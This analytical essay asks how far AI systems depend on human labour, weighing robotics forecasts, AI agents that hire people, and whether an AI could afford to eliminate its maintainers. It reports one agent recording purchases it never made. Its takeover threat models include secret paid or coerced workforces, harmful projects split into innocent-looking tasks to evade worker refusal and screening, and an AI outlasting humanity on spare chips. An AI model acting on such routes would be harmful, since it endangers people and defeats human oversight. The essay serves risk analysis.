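Lee's pessimism comes from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots delivered lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well and needed no breakthrough, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company is now much bigger, but the robots are still not everywhere. Even after someone builds a robot with all the abilities of a human body, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

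Starship is weak evidence about robots that could replace most workers because, as Lee himself says, delivering lunch was never very profitable. A small self-sufficient population would also need far fewer than a billion robots. His stronger argument is that the remaining human jobs are scattered around the world. People climb telephone poles, repair machines in remote mines and crawl under buildings to connect cables. If AI needs a material from a mine in Chile where robots can do 99 per cent of the work, someone still has to be there to do the rest.

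How much human labour an AI would still need depends heavily on whether automation arrives one industry at a time or in many at once. Suppose 50 industries are essential and each has a 95 per cent chance of running without people in ten years. If those chances are independent, the chance that all 50 do is about 8 per cent. If one kind of general-purpose robot can do the work in all of them, it is closer to 95 per cent. Cotra's forecast is reasonable only if something like the second case is true. Today's robots give little support for it yet, because they do worse as their work becomes more varied.

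*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) gives a third, even slower forecast. It lists 21 technologies that AI would need to survive physically, including self-repair, energy supply and hardware manufacturing. Yamakawa concludes that complete independence could take more than a century at current levels of technology, or much less with human help. However, he got the difficulty ratings by asking language models to score each technology on a five-level scale, where the top level meant that a solution might take over a century. The forecast is therefore little more than a summary of what language models in 2024 had learned about the subject.

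Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra would track the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoids and how well general-purpose robots cope with small surprises. She would move her forecast later if progress stalled. Lee would focus most on cost and ease of repair. They differ on specialised machines. Cotra would count any automation of chip plants and power stations as progress towards self-sufficiency, but Lee expects such machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of a job and leave the rest to a person indefinitely. If robotics advanced rapidly and companies still built few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people remained essential.

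Humanoid production has grown quickly since then, but most buyers still want the robots for research, entertainment or training data. The growth is some evidence for Cotra's view of how many robots could be built, but it doesn't yet address Lee's concerns about their cost and durability. Self-sufficiency before 2030 looks very unlikely, because even if the software were ready, companies would have to automate the mines, the chip plants and the grid within about three years.

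### How many people, and which ones

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people, and Lee did not dispute this. Nobody seems to have counted them, which would be difficult because AI shares its suppliers with everyone else. A power station that sends 2 per cent of its electricity to data centres would still need almost its full staff if it produced only that 2 per cent. On the other hand, an AI that cared only about its own survival could close airlines and clothing factories, though it would have to keep many farms and hospitals open to feed and treat its remaining workers.

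The number matters because it determines how an AI could get the labour and who could withhold it.

| People needed | How an AI might get their labour | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| A million | Ordinary jobs in many companies, or the support of governments | Workers, voters and governments in many places |
| Ten thousand | A large company, or a single state | That state, its neighbours, or a few groups of specialists |
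| A hundred | A small group of paid, loyal or frightened people | Only the group itself, unless outsiders found it |

Cotra points out that a few willing defectors or people acting under threat become a serious danger once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of helpers. Secrecy also becomes possible. If each person who knew the truth had a one in a thousand chance of reporting it, a group of 100 would keep the secret about 90 per cent of the time, while a group of 10,000 would keep it about one time in 22,000. These figures assume that the helpers know who they are working for, which most employees of an AI-run company might not.

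Cotra and Lee disagree about how few human workers an AI could get by with before it needed none. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might fill the gaps left by millions of robots. Lee thinks far more would have to stay, possibly tens of millions, because their jobs are scattered. He adds that if an AI needed only a thousand bodies, it could use poor robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

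The skills of the people helping an AI would matter as much as their number. If the AI could guide anyone through a job, it could replace a worker who refused. But if only a hundred engineers knew how to repair an essential machine, they could stop the whole system by refusing, however many other people were willing to help.

### People as a substitute for robots

Cotra describes unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces so that an AI can see their work and tell them what to do. Lee thinks a whole society could run this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he doubts people would tolerate it. Simple versions already exist in warehouses, where workers hear through a headset which shelf to visit, and in delivery apps, which assign orders to drivers.

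Davidson and Hadshar expect AI-directed human labour to be the first stage of their industrial explosion, because it needs better AI but no better robots. They estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold:

2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run companies) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, which they round down to about 10

The first factor comes from the gap between average and excellent workers, which AI coaching might close. The second comes from a similar gap between companies. The third depends on many office workers moving to manual jobs once AI had taken over their old ones.

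The estimate is probably too high. Some of the gap between workers reflects strength and practice, which instructions can't supply, and some of the gap between companies reflects better equipment. Doubling the workforce does little if a factory has no spare machines. Multiplying the three factors assumes that none of these limits overlap. With factors of 1.3, 1.7 and 1.2, the total gain would be only about 2.7-fold. A networked AI would still benefit from human labour without any gain in output, since people can already do the repairs that its robots can't.

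In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky suggests that an AI could get people's cooperation by giving its allies valuable inventions or instructions for making money, threatening political leaders and company heads, or making a deal with a government. Paying wages would be simpler, and the workers would have no reason to think they were taking sides.

### AI agents that hire people

Andon Labs, the start-up behind Project Vend, tested whether an AI can be a boss. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, and told it to make a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. It also made scheduling mistakes and placed large unnecessary orders. Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* reports that Luna later dismissed an employee for repeated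 lateness and other problems, but only after human prompting.

The "AI boss" depended on Andon Labs, which is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). A café in Sweden that the company runs the same way has passed a labour inspection. In a separate trial, about 25 journalists sent orders to another Andon agent, which lost track of some and recorded purchases it had never made. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson said the agent does well with one task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once. A networked AI could give each request to a different copy of itself, but the copies would have to coordinate.

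RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire strangers for single tasks. It claims more than 787,000 worker profiles in over 100 countries. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings that month, with a median pay of $25 per worker. These had attracted almost 51,000 applications, so willing workers greatly outnumbered the jobs. A third of the listings had been posted through channels meant for software, but people can use those channels too.

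AI agents are probably a small minority of the employers. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 779 listings from the end of May. Only 72 were labelled as having an agent or bot as the employer, and these came from 20 account names. Slightly under half of the listings required physical action, and employers had already cancelled 404 of the 779. Two rival sites had almost no jobs.

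*Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that the site's founder confirmed in October that people had posted most of the listings. One worker earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired him. His employer was actually an artist who wanted to try the site.

RentAHuman also reports helping with an experimental AI-managed laundromat and hiring people to record household chores as training data for robots. These cases show that an agent can find people for short, simple jobs, but none comes close to directing a waterworks crew for years.

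### Refusal, law, detection and payment

Workers can refuse an order only if they recognise what is wrong with it. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 300 of the 303 listings were labelled "human", including every one that arrived through a software channel, so workers could not tell who or what was employing them. An employer can also divide a harmful project into tasks that look innocent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent which hires people gains all their physical abilities, including driving and moving objects. But a person who accepts a $25 errand from a stranger may still refuse to do something obviously dangerous, and skilled workers are harder to mislead because they understand more of what they are doing.

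Screening could stop some of the abuse. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple rules, which flagged 52 of the listings as suspicious with one false alarm, but the site was not using any such screening at the time. Rules that check each listing separately would miss a project divided among many workers. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls for filters that check how tasks fit together, which is especially hard if an AI spreads the tasks over several sites.

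The law is less settled, and the same review lists open questions about which country's rules apply, how a worker can consent to having an AI as a client, and who is liable when an agent's instructions are illegal. In practice, an AI still needs people or companies to sign leases, employ staff and open bank accounts in their own names, as Andon Labs did for Luna. Courts and regulators can hold those people or companies responsible if they can identify and locate them.

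The need to pay workers limits both small and large schemes. A reporter who worked through the site RentAHuman for two days earned nothing (Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026), and few people would keep working for an employer that didn't pay them. Paying 10 million workers $20,000 each would cost $200 billion a year, and the workforce would be almost five times as large as that of Walmart, the world's largest private employer. Tax offices and banks would notice an organisation of that size.

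An AI also has to check that the work was done. More than a third of the listings YeckehZaare studied asked for a photograph as proof, and almost a third asked workers to prove their identity. A photograph of a closed valve could be a week old, and a worker who disliked the job could close the wrong valve on purpose. Human managers can be deceived in the same ways, but they can visit the site to check.

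All four obstacles would hinder an AI using a secret workforce much more than one that legitimate companies had put in charge of their existing staff, contracts, payroll and supervisors. The second arrangement is realistic for simple businesses within a few years. It would become dangerous only if the owners lost the ability to overrule the AI, and the workers might not notice when that happened.

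### Whether an AI could afford to eliminate its maintainers

Some people find this dependence reassuring. AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone would also kill itself, because nobody would be left to run the grid or make chips. RAND's requirement that an AI survive without human maintainers rests on the same reasoning.

A very capable AI might learn to do the work, but AI Impacts argues that it could not be sure of succeeding until it had tested the whole supply chain, and that people would notice an AI making chips and maintaining its own power grid much more easily than one hiding its aims. This argument is convincing if the AI has to build the supply chain in secret, but less so if companies automate their plants for profit, as Cotra expects, because ordinary business would then test the supply chain.

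A critical reader of the essay objected that it exaggerates the AI's difficulties by overlooking obvious partial solutions, such as spare chips. If chips fail at a constant rate and last six years on average, the share still working after t years is e^(−t/6), which takes about 28 years to fall to 1 per cent. Real chips may wear out at closer to the same time, but unused ones should last longer. An AI that needed only a small fraction of the world's chips might therefore have many years to learn how to make more. It would have to solve the power problem much sooner, using whatever robots existed when the people died.

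The argument also depends on the AI caring about the distant future and judging its own abilities correctly. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without long-term goals might not mind destroying itself, but thinks such an AI would also have less reason to seize power. An AI that overestimated its abilities could still kill everyone, even if it then shut down a month later.

Another route would avoid large robots. Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI might direct laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee thinks the technology could take decades to develop. Nobody has yet built machines of this kind that could maintain a power grid or a chip plant.

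An AI's need for human labour protects people much less against a takeover that leaves them alive. Rulers have always depended on the labour of the people they ruled, and Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over and stay in control while people still did essential physical work. This need does even less to prevent disruption, since an attacker can black out a city without endangering data centres on another grid.

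An AI's need for human labour gives people some bargaining power. Yamakawa suggests that humanity might delay AI's self-sufficiency to keep that power, but warns that this could worsen relations with an AI that was trying to survive. A threat to stop work is credible only if enough people can agree to carry it out. A walkout by power-station crews would harm homes and hospitals as well as the AI, which is also the drawback of shutting down data centres.
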